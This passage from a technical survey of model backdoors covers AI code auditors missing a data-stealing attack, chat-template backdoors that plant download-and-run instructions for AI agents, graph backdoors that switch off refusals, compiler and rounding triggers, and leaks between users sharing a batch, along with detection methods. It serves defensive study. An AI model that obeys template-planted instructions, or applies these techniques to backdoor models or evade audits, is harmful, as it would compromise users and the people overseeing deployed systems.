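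Li and colleagues ran Bandit, Semgrep, YARA and ModelScan on the complete project and got no alerts. ModelScan inspects weight files, so it had little chance of finding anything, but the other three are among the tools a cautious company would use on Python code.

They then gave the whole project to two language models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro for 20 audits and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 10. None of the 30 reports identified a backdoor or the extraction of training data. The reports described the code as unconventional engineering or routine data maintenance.

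The instructions partly explain this result. Li and colleagues asked for a code safety review covering security vulnerabilities, risks to the model's weights or training data, and departures from good PyTorch practice. They left out any mention of backdoors because an unsuspecting user would not ask about them. The experiment therefore measures what a routine review would notice, and can't show whether the same models would have found the attack if told to look for it.

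Li and colleagues reproduce a typical report, which comes closer to the truth than the score of zero implies. The auditor rated ordinary security risks as low and praised the code for verifying its weight file. But it rated the risk to data integrity as high because the code handled gradients in a non-standard way, which it thought could make training unstable. The attack works by adding its own gradients, so the auditor had probably found the right part of the code but misunderstood its purpose.

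A company that refused any repository with unexplained changes to gradients could have rejected this one based on that report. Li and colleagues audited only the malicious project, so the policy's false-positive rate, the share of clean repositories it would also reject, is unknown.

The 30 audits all examined the same project, so they are also less informative than audits of 30 different projects would be. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would include true success rates of up to 17 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 31 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only for this project and these instructions.

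### An earlier test in which a language model beat people

Langford and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that language models outperform humans at detecting architectural backdoors, but their small experiment supports this for only one of the two systems tested. On 21 January 2024, they gave the six backdoored image models from their human study to two free chatbots, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard. Bard identified many of the backdoors and generally did better than the human reviewers, but ChatGPT found none of them.

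Bard also flagged many harmless components and sometimes refused to answer. The test included no clean models, so it didn't measure how often Bard would wrongly flag one. The human reviewers had only two minutes per model, which made them easier to beat.

The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't show that AI auditors became worse between 2024 and 2026. Langford and colleagues asked the chatbots to detect architectural backdoors, while the later instructions described a general review. The chatbots received the definition of one image model at a time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol received a whole project. The hidden logic also differed. The parts of an architectural backdoor all lie between the model's input and output, but the secret-stealing code acts during training. To understand that code, an auditor has to connect what happens to the data, the gradients and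 the later queries.

The attackers' preparation may also have mattered. The 2024 backdoors were meant to get past people reading quickly, whereas Li and colleagues designed their code to withstand auditing. Their result is therefore a better guide to how auditing would perform against an adaptive attacker.

A fairer test of AI auditors would give the same models both clean and malicious projects, with and without a warning about backdoors. Neither study did this. For now, a company can reasonably use a language model to list odd passages for a person to examine, but a report with no malicious findings is weak evidence that the code is safe.

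### Refusing code, tracing data and monitoring training

The most direct defence that Li and colleagues propose is to leave `trust_remote_code` off by default. How much this restricts a company depends on the models it wants. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in only 1.7 per cent of all Hugging Face repositories in their study. But Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied with the model. For these, a company would have to wait for a trusted implementation or choose another model.

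If the company does run the code, someone can trace how data moves through it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that careful manual tracing might expose their attack. For architectural backdoors, a tool such as CodeQL could in principle do part of the tracing that Langford and colleagues recommend to human reviewers. A rule could check whether the photograph reaches any part of the model other than its first trainable layer, rather than whether an operation is dangerous. It would need exceptions for legitimate connections, and it would miss a detector that reads the model's output.

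Monitoring can continue during training, usually by watching the loss, a measure of the model's errors that normally falls as training proceeds. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the reported loss stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, so watching it would not have been enough to detect the attack. They suggest recording statistics on the gradients and the size of the changes in each layer, and limiting the code's ability to define its own gradient calculations. Their attack concentrated its changes in the later layers, so a monitor that tracks each layer might detect it, but they did not test this.

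One defence they tested was differentially private training, which limits how much the model can learn from any single example. It stopped the attack completely but removed more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning. They also warn that malicious model code could switch the protection off, since it runs in the same training program. A gradient monitor could have the same weakness. Removing passwords and other secrets from the data before training avoids this problem, because the code then has no secrets to steal.

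These training monitors would not help with the plate reader. Langford and colleagues found that an architectural backdoor can leave the trained weights exactly as they would be without it. A monitor would then have nothing unusual to record.

### Chat templates as programs

A company that refuses all Python from a repository may still run the uploader's code in the form of a chat template. Language models for personal computers often come as GGUF files, which pack the template together with the weights, settings and tokenizer. The software that runs the model executes the template before every reply, without checking whether the user trusts it.

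Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language for assembling text. A template labels and joins the messages in a conversation, and it can also test conditions. For instance, it might insert a default instruction if the operator has not supplied one.

Many programs run templates in a restricted environment that stops them from opening files or starting other software. A flaw disclosed in 2024 showed why this restriction matters. It allowed a template to execute any Python code in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models. Fixing the flaw did not stop backdoored templates that only add text, because templates are meant to add text. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* tested such backdoors on 18 models. When the trigger phrase appeared, the average accuracy of factual answers fell from 90 to 15 per cent. The backdoors had no measurable effect on inputs without the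 trigger. The scanners on Hugging Face let these files through because each checks for other threats, such as malware or unsafe pickle data, and the platform treats a template as a setting.

Attackers have since used altered templates outside the laboratory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan, which the security site Malspark published in November, found five malicious models from two accounts.

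Three of them targeted AI agents, language models that can operate a computer. If a certain phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. These templates fit the definition of a backdoor. The attack in the other two models had no trigger. Their GGUF files carried a remote-control program beyond the part that the software reads, and their templates added an instruction to start every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user copied and ran it.

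### What the scan could count

Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the risk is higher for people who use GGUF files. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, about 180,000 repositories contained such files in April 2026, and five in 180,000 is about one in 36,000.

The scan's total is a minimum, because it covered only public repositories on a single day, 26 November. The attacker switched on two of the five templates that day. A check of those two templates a day earlier would have found nothing wrong with them, though it could still have found the hidden program in the files. The total also leaves out trigger logic that nobody recognised, including any stored in weights or in ordinary-looking model code.

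The number of victims is harder still to estimate. Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November. The count reached 2,807 before the platform finished removing them on 29 November, as 黃 reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* for the Hong Kong news site HK01. The original post's headline equates downloads with victims, but Düzgün notes in the text that one person can download a model several times. Downloading a model also caused no harm unless an agent received the trigger phrase and obeyed the instruction, or a user ran the command.

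Download counts can also be false. The fake OpenAI repository from May showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but the attackers may have inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026).

Totals from different scans are comparable only if they count the same thing. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. Those 51,700 models are over 10,000 times as many as the five in the November scan, but Protect AI's figure includes anything suspicious, whereas the five models contained confirmed attacks and were still online.

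Templates are easier to check than model code. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* recommends comparing a downloaded template with the original developer's version, which would show any added lines. However, many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a difference does not prove an attack. The paper also proposes a rule that flags templates that search the user's message for a specific phrase and then insert an instruction. The rule would have caught the researchers' own examples, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about it could write a template that avoids the pattern.

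The small number of distinct templates helps defenders. The 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April contained only 3,130 of them. If the rule wrongly flagged 1 per cent of these templates, even a small team could read the 31 or so short programs.

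## Inspecting the computation graph of an exported model

Trigger logic in model code is hard to recognise because the same calculation can take many forms in Python. Exporting the model as a computation graph lets an inspector study the calculation itself.

### What a graph shows that a printed model does not

Each node of the graph in an ONNX file is one of a fixed set of operators, such as matrix multiplication or comparison. The file also stores the weights and any other constants the operators need.

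Printing a PyTorch model lists its modules, which are the components the code creates when it builds the model. The printout does not show what the `forward` method does with them.

For *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) of the security company HiddenLayer built two versions of a small network that decides whether a photograph contains a person. The second version answers "no person" whenever there is a red square in the top-left corner. Both versions create the same eight modules, so their printouts would be identical. The extra logic is in the second version's `forward` method and uses basic operations that belong to no module.

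The difference is easy to see in the exported graphs. The original is a single chain of operations from the photograph to the answer. The altered graph has the same chain plus three branches that start at the photograph, check its colour channels and lead to operations that select between two answers.

### ShadowLogic in two language models

*ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) added trigger logic to the exported graphs of two language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. Both models normally refuse harmful requests, but when a prompt began with a trigger phrase, the altered graph applied a steering vector that suppressed the refusal.

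The researchers tested the models on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0 to 62 per cent for Phi-3 and from 0 to 70 per cent for Llama 3.2. Responses took about 1.2 per cent longer, or roughly 5 milliseconds on top of 400. Ordinary answers looked the same as before, although the researchers report no benchmark scores to confirm this.

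An inspector would find added constants and control-flow nodes in the altered graphs, which determine whether the model carries out one calculation or another. Schulz and colleagues made these additions resemble normal model functions, so they may be hard to recognise by eye. Schulz and colleagues expect a comparison with the original graph to expose the additions, but they did not test any detection method.

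### Persistence through conversion and fine-tuning

Schulz and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive fine-tuning. HiddenLayer's evidence comes from the much smaller person detector. Ring and Divyanshu compared the detector's architectural backdoor with a weight backdoor they had trained into the same network with the same red-square trigger. They then fine-tuned both models on clean photographs.

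| Model | Correct on clean photographs | Attacker's answer on triggered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| Architectural backdoor | 76.77% | 100% |
| Architectural backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

Ring and Divyanshu write that fine-tuning more than halved the effect of the weight backdoor. Their figures suggest that it removed the backdoor completely, since even the original model gave the attacker's answer on 36 per cent of triggered photographs. However, this backdoor was weak and lowered the model's accuracy by nine percentage points, and better weight backdoors can survive more training.

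The architectural backdoor also kept working after conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for running models quickly. A converter reproduces the model's calculations, including any trigger logic.

### Five checks on a small graph

Suppose the road company also downloads a small language model to answer drivers' questions. The model's raw input is a list of token numbers. An embedding step looks up a vector for each token, four layers process the vectors, and a final step computes a score for each possible next token. The company has a graph of the same architecture from a developer it trusts.

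| Node | Inputs in the trusted graph | Inputs in the audited graph |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Token numbers | Token numbers |
| Layer 1 | Embedding | Embedding |
| Layer 2 | Layer 1 | Layer 1 |
| Layer 3 | Layer 2 | Layer 2 **and token numbers** |
| Layer 4 | Layer 3 | Layer 3 |
| Output scores | Layer 4 | Layer 4 |

The audited graph has one extra edge, from the token numbers to layer 3. The inspector can find it as follows:

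1. List the operations in each layer. Layers 1, 2 and 4 contain the same ones, but layer 3 also has a comparison and a selection between two results.
2. Trace the raw input. Token numbers are only labels, so a language model normally uses them just to look up embeddings. Here they also go to layer 3.
3. Look for paths that skip the normal layers. The inspector deletes the embedding from the graph and checks whether any route still leads from the token numbers to the output scores. The trusted graph has none, but the audited graph has one through layers 3 and 4.
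4. Look for constants with no role in training. Layer 3 contains a fixed vector of eight numbers, the same length as the hidden state, which has no counterpart in the other layers. Legitimate constants include the tiny number that many layers add to avoid dividing by zero.
5. Compare the two graphs. The comparison shows the extra edge, the two extra operations and the extra vector, and nothing else.

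These findings don't prove there is a backdoor. The inspector still has to work out what the added operations do, for instance by running layer 3 with and without them on various prompts. If the operations change the hidden state only when particular tokens appear, the company has good reason to reject the model.

In a large model, the third check has to test whether any path avoids the embedding, because there are too many paths to examine separately. The residual stream lets information pass either through a layer or around it, so a model with 32 layers has at least 2³² paths, or about four billion. A program can run this test by following each edge once.

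The inspector should also trace the output scores, as in a review of model code, because a trigger detector that reads them may leave no unusual path from the raw input.

Childress and colleagues warn that graph inspection often misses interleaved backdoors. The first four checks look for unusual features, so an adaptive attacker could use an interleaved backdoor to pass them. The fifth is stronger because it compares the graph with an exact reference, which reveals every added operation, however ordinary it looks. The comparison has to cover constants as well as connections, and it can't determine whether a changed weight is malicious if legitimate fine-tuning might also have changed it.

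Schulz and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of each trusted graph in a public registry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. ONNX has no built-in integrity check of this kind. A company could compare hashes automatically each time it installs a model.

A hash can differ for innocent reasons, such as a newer version of the export software. Many developers also run their graphs through an optimiser, which rearranges operations to make the model faster. Schulz and colleagues cite tests of the ONNX Optimizer on more than 500 models, in which optimisation altered the accuracy of nearly 30 per cent of the classification networks. The company would then need to compare the graphs in detail to distinguish such changes from added trigger logic.

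### Why harmless models have shortcuts too

An edge that bypasses part of a network can be there for good engineering reasons. Many image classifiers use skip connections, which carry information past one or more layers and make deep networks easier to train. Childress and colleagues describe skip connections as benign and widely used, and note that automated design programs often produce networks with many of them.

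Even the edge in the example could be legitimate. Software often pads short texts so that it can process them alongside longer ones, and the attention layers must ignore the padding. A graph may compute which tokens are padding from their numbers and send the result to every layer. Google's Gemma 3n has a more direct connection, using the token numbers to look up additional vectors for each layer. A rule that rejected every path from the token numbers to a middle layer would reject Gemma 3n.

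A better rule would depend on what information the path carries. A language model could plausibly contain a table of learned vectors covering the whole vocabulary, but a comparison with a few particular tokens needs an explanation. The two are difficult to distinguish automatically because both consist of standard operators.

### What security companies say about their rules

JFrog and Palo Alto Networks both describe architectural backdoors in ONNX files. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* lists hidden layers that activate under specific conditions, structures that bypass important calculations, and conditional paths. It doesn't explain how JFrog's scanner identifies them.

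According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, an architectural backdoor is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. The company recommends viewing a flagged model in Netron, a free program that draws computation graphs, or contacting the model's creator.

Neither Protect AI, the security company behind the hub's alert for ONNX backdoors, nor JFrog gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate for its rule. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) promises fewer false positives and false negatives but does not say how common either is. JFrog says that its scanner eliminates 96 per cent of the false positives from existing scanners on Hugging Face, but this is the company's own figure and covers alerts of all kinds, so it can't show how well the ONNX rule works.

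In *security warning on model.onnx*, the Hugging Face user hugging-joe asked the developers at Minish Lab about a reported architectural backdoor in their model potion-base-8M. The developers replied that they believed the alert was a false positive and suggested that the model's unconventional forward pass had caused it. They also pointed to their public export code, which they said contained no suspicious branches. Nobody in the discussion identified which operations had caused the alert.

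Models from large companies can receive the same warning. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records that a scan on 27 July 2026 marked an NVIDIA model as suspicious under the ONNX backdoor rule. The entry does not identify which part of the graph caused the alert, so users cannot use it to judge whether the warning is right.

As of July 2025, Childress and colleagues knew of no public analysis that had triggered a backdoor in any of the flagged models on Hugging Face. They therefore call these models suspicious, although elsewhere in their survey they describe the same cases as confirmed. Measuring the rules' error rates would require a large collection of models with backdoors in known locations. They found few architectural backdoors in existing benchmarks, and no detailed labels for the backdoors' parts.

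### Loading the weights into trusted code

If the model has a well-known architecture, the company can avoid the uploader's graph by loading only the downloaded weights into trusted model code. This removes an architectural backdoor but not a weight backdoor.

Loading the weights also provides a check, because the loading software compares the tensors in the file with the names and shapes that the trusted code defines. If the uploader had stored the eight-number vector from the example as an extra tensor in layer 3, PyTorch's standard loading function would stop with an error naming it, while the Transformers library would normally load the rest and print a warning.

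Unexpected tensors are often harmless. They may be left over from training or from an older version of the code, for example, but the company should still find out what used them. A missing tensor or one with the wrong shape also deserves attention, because it suggests that the downloaded model differs from its stated architecture.

A perfect match does not rule out a trigger detector in the uploader's code, because a detector can work without adding anything to the weight file. This does not matter as long as the company discards that code.

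Recovering the weights from an exported graph can be harder. Export and optimisation software may rename tensors or merge several steps into one, so the stored numbers no longer correspond to the original layers. The company would do better to start with a safetensors file, if the uploader provides one.

The method fails for a new architecture because the uploader's code may be the only implementation. The company could write its own from a published description, but this takes considerable work, and a missing detail could make the model inaccurate. It could compare the two versions' outputs on clean inputs to check its own, but matching outputs would not rule out trigger-activated behaviour in the uploader's version.

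### When the compiled program differs from the graph

Even a complete inspection of the graph may not cover the program that runs, because a compiler often translates the graph into instructions for a particular kind of chip, combining or rearranging operations to save time.

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor during this translation while leaving the training data, weights and original architecture clean. The researchers modified TVM, a widely used compiler, and tested the backdoor on image and text models. It worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on clean ones.

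Clifford and colleagues then examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool for analysing programs without their source code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a model of tens of thousands of lines. They call detection at this stage "intractable in general", although an inspector who already knew the precise attack might succeed. They recommend establishing the provenance of every component, including the compiler, and rejecting precompiled models for safety-critical uses.

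More recent attacks work with unmodified compilers by exploiting rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Compilers change the order of operations, so a compiled model's outputs usually differ very slightly from the original's.

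Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, trained image classifiers to amplify the numerical differences that compilation introduces when a trigger was present. They tested six models with three compilers on two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean models. After compilation, at least 96 per cent of triggered images produced the attacker's answer in every test. On clean images, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

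Chen and colleagues also found patterns that made compilation change the answers of 31 of 100 popular image models on Hugging Face. This does not mean that attackers had planted backdoors in those models. The researchers first adjusted images until each model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny rounding difference could reverse them, and the resulting patterns were fairly large. Existing methods for verifying compilers would not solve the problem, because they mainly check for logical errors, and this kind of rounding is normal behaviour.

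Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to seven language models in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*. They altered only the weights, so loading those weights into trusted code would not remove the backdoor. The backdoor activates when the prompt contains a trigger and the operator has turned on a setting that makes the model run faster. With PyTorch's Inductor compiler, the attack succeeded on an average of 85.1 per cent of triggered inputs. Without the compiler, the models answered about 89 per cent of those inputs correctly, so an auditor who happened to use the trigger would usually see nothing wrong.

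Additional training on clean data was the most effective defence that Wang and colleagues tested, reducing the attack's success rate to 2 per cent or less for every model. It worked less well on Chen and colleagues' image classifiers. After fine-tuning, the trigger still worked on 24 per cent of images for one model and 18 per cent for another, compared with about 10 per cent for clean models. Higher numerical precision did not reliably stop the language-model attack, but it made the backdoor also respond without the compiler, which would make the backdoor easier to find in an audit.

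Different chips can also round numbers differently, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that these differences can activate hidden behaviour. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) used rounding differences to make a language model write unsafe code on one kind of Nvidia chip. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the model's code was vulnerable 49.0 per cent of the time on that chip and 15.7 per cent of the time on the chip representing an auditor's. The rate was 11.8 per cent before the researchers trained the model to write unsafe code.

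This attack needs no trigger in the prompt, so the company could expose it by testing the model on the hardware it plans to use. That test alone would not expose the backdoors of Chen and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, which also need a trigger in the input. Loose and colleagues found that using 32-bit arithmetic or removing the least important tenth of the weights broke the link between hardware and output in a simpler version of their attack. They did not test these defences against an attacker who had prepared for them. The 32-bit arithmetic also made the model considerably slower.

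## Proving that users in a batch cannot affect each other

An inspector who finds nothing suspicious in a computation graph still can't be sure it is harmless. But it is possible to prove the narrower property that people who share a model on the same server cannot read or change each other's results.

### Several requests in one tensor

Handling requests one at a time leaves much of a processor idle, so servers use batched inference. They stack requests from several users as the rows of one tensor and run it through the model in a single forward pass. They then split the output and return one row to each user.

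Suppose a hosting firm runs the plate reader for both the road company and a nearby car park, and a batch contains one photograph from each. A correct model keeps the two rows separate, so the road company gets the same plate number whatever is in the car park's photograph.

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed that an altered architecture can break this separation. They changed the computation graph of Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google chatbot, so that a trigger at the start of one user's prompt affected another user in the same batch. They demonstrated three effects:

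- The attacker receives the answer meant for the victim.
- The victim receives the answer to the attacker's prompt.
- A steering vector changes how the model answers the victim. In one example, a user who mentioned a stomach ache got a threat to report them to a security team. Steering can also make the model repeat the victim's question, which exposes the question as well as the answer.

The first two effects occurred every time the trigger appeared, but steering was less predictable. Together, the backdoors for the first two added 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000. An attacker normally can't choose who shares the batch, so targeting a particular person is hard, but the attacker can still steal data from whoever is in it.

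### Labels that record who could have influenced a number

The property that these backdoors violate is called non-interference. Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be a batch of inputs from n users, and let fᵢ(x) be the output for user i. Non-interference means that for every user i and any two batches x and x′,

if xᵢ = x′ᵢ, then fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x′).

Isolation means that replacing everyone else's input never changes user i's output. There are far too many possible batches to test this directly, so Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker, which uses information-flow control, a method of tracking where data can travel in a program. The checker gives each user a numbered label and works out which users' data could have influenced each value in the model's computation graph.

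Recording the full set of labels would take a lot of computing resources, because 64 users can form 2⁶⁴ different sets. The checker keeps only the smallest and largest labels, so a number that depends on user 3 alone is recorded as (3, 3), and one that depends on users 3, 5 and 9 is recorded as (3, 9). The second pair omits user 5, but its two different entries are enough to show that the number mixes users.

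When an operation combines two numbers with labels (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets

(min(a, c), max(b, d)).

Weights and other constants have the neutral label (+∞, −∞), so multiplying user 3's number by a weight leaves the label at (3, 3). Combining labels never narrows the range, so no later operation can turn a mixed label back into a single-user one. A separate flag marks values from a random number generator.

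Each kind of operation needs a rule for its labels:

| Kind of operation | Examples | Label of each output number |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one number at a time | Replacing negatives with zero, sine | Same as the input |
| Combines two numbers | Addition, logical "and" | The two labels combined |
| Summarises many numbers | Maximum, matrix multiplication, convolution | The labels of all the numbers that feed into it, combined |
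| Rearranges a tensor | Reshape, flatten | Moves with the number |
| Reads or writes at chosen positions | Gather, scatter | Set by a custom rule for each operation |
| Generates random numbers | Random normal | Neutral, with the random flag; later rules must allow for any value |

The checker also tracks influence through conditions. If one user's input only determines which of two values the model selects, the checker still counts that user as influencing the result.

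A graph passes if every number in each user's output carries that user's label and no other. Checking only that each output has a single label would miss a graph that always swaps two users' answers.

The rules are conservative. If they are correct, a graph that mixes users can't pass, but a harmless graph can fail. For example, subtracting a number from itself always gives zero, whatever the user's data, but the result keeps that user's label.

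### One graph with and without a leak

In this miniature plate reader, each photograph consists of two numbers. The road company has label 1 and the car park has label 2. The last two rows of the table show an altered graph in which step 4 takes the largest value in the whole tensor instead of in each row.

| Operation | Road company's values | Label | Car park's values | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
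| Input | 1, 2 | (1, 1) | 3, 1 | (2, 2) |
| 1. Multiply by weights, giving the sum and difference | 3, −1 | (1, 1) | 4, 2 | (2, 2) |
| 2. Add the constants 1 and 0 | 4, −1 | (1, 1) | 5, 2 | (2, 2) |
| 3. Replace negatives with zero | 4, 0 | (1, 1) | 5, 2 | (2, 2) |
| 4. Find the largest value in each row | 4 | (1, 1) | 5 | (2, 2) |
| 5. Divide each row by that value | 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 1, 0.4 | (2, 2) |
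| 4 (altered). Find the largest value in the tensor | 5 | (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 2) |
| 5 (altered). Divide both rows by that value | 0.8, 0 | (1, 2) | 1, 0.4 | (1, 2) |

The original graph passes and the altered one fails, correctly, because it leaks. If the car park's first input were 7 instead of 3, the largest value would be 9, and the road company's first output would fall from 0.8 to 0.44.

The car park's output is the same in both versions for this batch, so comparing outputs would not reveal that the road company can affect it. The label (1, 2) reveals this because it covers every possible input. The checker needs only the label columns, so there is no need to find a photograph that would expose the problem.

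### What the checker found in 1,680 model files

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on files from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. They took the 8-bit and 16-bit versions of each model from all 519 repositories with permissive licences, which gave 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte. The checker proved that 361 files were free of leaks between users and reported leaks in 269.

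The other 1,050 files, nearly two-thirds of the total, got neither result. The checker needs a valid graph, a fixed size for every tensor, a known batch dimension and a rule for every operation. It can't handle models in which a tensor's size depends on the user's data, and its developers expect new operations to keep appearing.

Each proof took less than 30 minutes on a server with 32 virtual processors, even for the largest models. However, each proof covers only one set of input sizes, such as four prompts of 512 tokens each. An attacker who knew this could design a backdoor that activates only at other sizes, so Küchler and colleagues say operators must check every variant they deploy. With 32 batch sizes and ten prompt lengths, that would be 320 checks, or up to 160 hours of computing. An operator could reduce the number of checks by padding requests to a few standard sizes.

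### A leak that nobody planted

All 269 leaks came from a legitimate operation called DynamicQuantizeLinear. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. According to ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, this operation computes a single scale for the whole tensor:

scale = (max(0, largest value) − min(0, smallest value)) / 255 for 8-bit numbers.

It then rounds every value to a multiple of the scale. Suppose the road company's row is (−3, 1.34) and the car park's is (2, 0.5). The scale is 5/255, and the road company's 1.34 rounds to about 1.333. If the car park's 2 were 12, the scale would be 15/255 and the same 1.34 would round to about 1.353, so the car park's photograph can slightly change the road company's calculation.

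These 269 files made up 43 per cent of those with a result. The rate across the hub could be quite different, because the researchers deliberately included 8-bit versions, where this operation occurs.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Quantamination* that an attacker could use the leak to recover another user's text from tiny changes in the probabilities of the attacker's own output. Küchler and colleagues had thought the leak might be difficult to exploit. The *Quantamination* experiments used three small language models, with one attacker and one victim in each batch and secrets of up to 20 tokens. For the two general-purpose models, 96 and 88 of 100 attempts finished within the four-hour limit, and the finished attempts recovered at least 99.6 per cent of the tokens.

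A commercial service would be a harder target. The largest model in these tests had only 135 million parameters, and real services add their own noise. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt to a hosted Llama model 20 times, the probabilities varied even though random sampling was nominally off.

Quantisation with a scale shared between tokens, which causes the leak, is the default in one 8-bit mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and in the standard tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch. Computing a separate scale for each token removes the leak. Foerster and colleagues note that this is also more accurate and can be faster on modern graphics processors, so operators have little reason to keep the shared scale.

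### What the proof takes on trust

The proof covers the graph but not the rest of the server, which users also depend on. Küchler and colleagues assume that the server assembles batches and returns answers correctly, that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and that anything stored between requests stays private. They leave out timing and treat tensor sizes as public. The checker's rules must also be correct, since a mistake in the rule for one operation would undermine the proof for every graph that uses that operation.

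Compilers introduce rounding differences when they translate a graph, and Chen and colleagues exploited these differences. A malicious compiler could do much worse by adding a connection between users after the graph has passed the check.

Rounding can also break strict non-interference on real hardware. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which a processor adds numbers, and so change a user's output. This is less alarming than the quantisation leak, because it depends on the size of the batch and does not require mixing its contents. *LLM-42* (2026) describes many common operations as position-invariant, meaning that at a fixed batch size, a request's result does not depend on its place in the batch. Software can remove the effect of batch size, but *CoRun* (2026) found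 that this slowed down every operation it measured.

Stored conversations are a more serious gap. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested llama-server, a program for running language models, with the option to save conversations to disk turned on. In all 200 trials, one customer with a valid access key could load another's saved conversation. Analysis of the model's graph would not have found this, because the fault was in the server's access rules.

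In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) enforce separation between users while the server is running. In one demonstration, they exploited a flaw in an older version of vLLM so that a user who introduced himself as Bob received the reply "Hello, Alice!" Their system, GIFT, is designed to work even if an attacker controls the serving software. It encrypts each user's data with a separate key and gives only a small trusted monitor access to the decrypted data and the graphics processor. The monitor records who owns each segment of the processor's memory and does not start any operation that would mix data from different owners.

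GIFT checks the programs that run on the graphics processor, so it covers part of the gap between the graph and the hardware. It reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 5 per cent, or by up to 10.7 per cent in a version that also protects data from the hosting company. It depends on trusted drivers and does not address timing leaks. Developers must help write the rules for each kind of operation, and Shi and colleagues have done so for 29 families.

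### Why the same method cannot prove that a model has no backdoor

Non-interference forbids every influence of one user on another, whatever triggers it and whatever the attacker's goal. The checker can therefore reject a connection between two rows without knowing its purpose. Computation graphs suit this analysis because they have few branches, unlike ordinary software, where the possible routes for data are usually too complicated to trace completely.

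Proving that a model contains no backdoor requires a precise definition of a backdoor. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) specifies the size of the trigger, the answer it should produce and how often it should work. In one example, Pham and Sun examined a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. They found statistical evidence that no trigger of the chosen size could make the network answer "0" at least 90 per cent of the time, and repeated the analysis for the other nine digits. The analysis does not cover larger triggers, less reliable ones or those that vary with the image.

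Tracking labels would not help with this broader question. The plate reader's answer should depend on the photograph, and the sticker is part of the photograph. If the checker gave every pixel its own label, nearly all the labels would reach the answer in both clean and backdoored models. An auditor could tell from the labels that a pixel might influence the answer, but not whether that influence is correct. To judge that, the auditor would need a definition of the correct answer for every possible photograph, and if a program could supply one, the company could use that program instead of the model. Cryptographic theorems set further limits on auditing for backdoors in the weights.

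A graph that passes can therefore contain any backdoor that affects only the person who sends the trigger, such as one activated by the sticker on the private road or by a secret phrase that switches off a chatbot's refusals.

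## Hidden-state trajectories in two vision-language models

An operator can monitor a model in use for backdoors that affect only the person who sends the trigger, by comparing the hidden states for each input with those for ordinary inputs. Briglia and colleagues built such a monitor to catch their own backdoor, which 13 of their 14 code reviewers had missed.

### A vector that the trigger switches on

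The backdoor adds a steering vector to the hidden state after one intermediate layer. If φᵢ(x) is the normal state after layer i for an input x, the altered model passes on

φ̃ᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) + s T(x)

to the next layer instead. T(x) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker chooses the vector s before releasing the model. It points from hidden states typical of one behaviour, such as answering a question, towards those typical of another, such as refusing.

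On a clean input, T(x) is 0, so the added term disappears and every later layer receives the same numbers as in the original model. The backdoor therefore left accuracy on clean inputs unchanged in all the question-answering tests.

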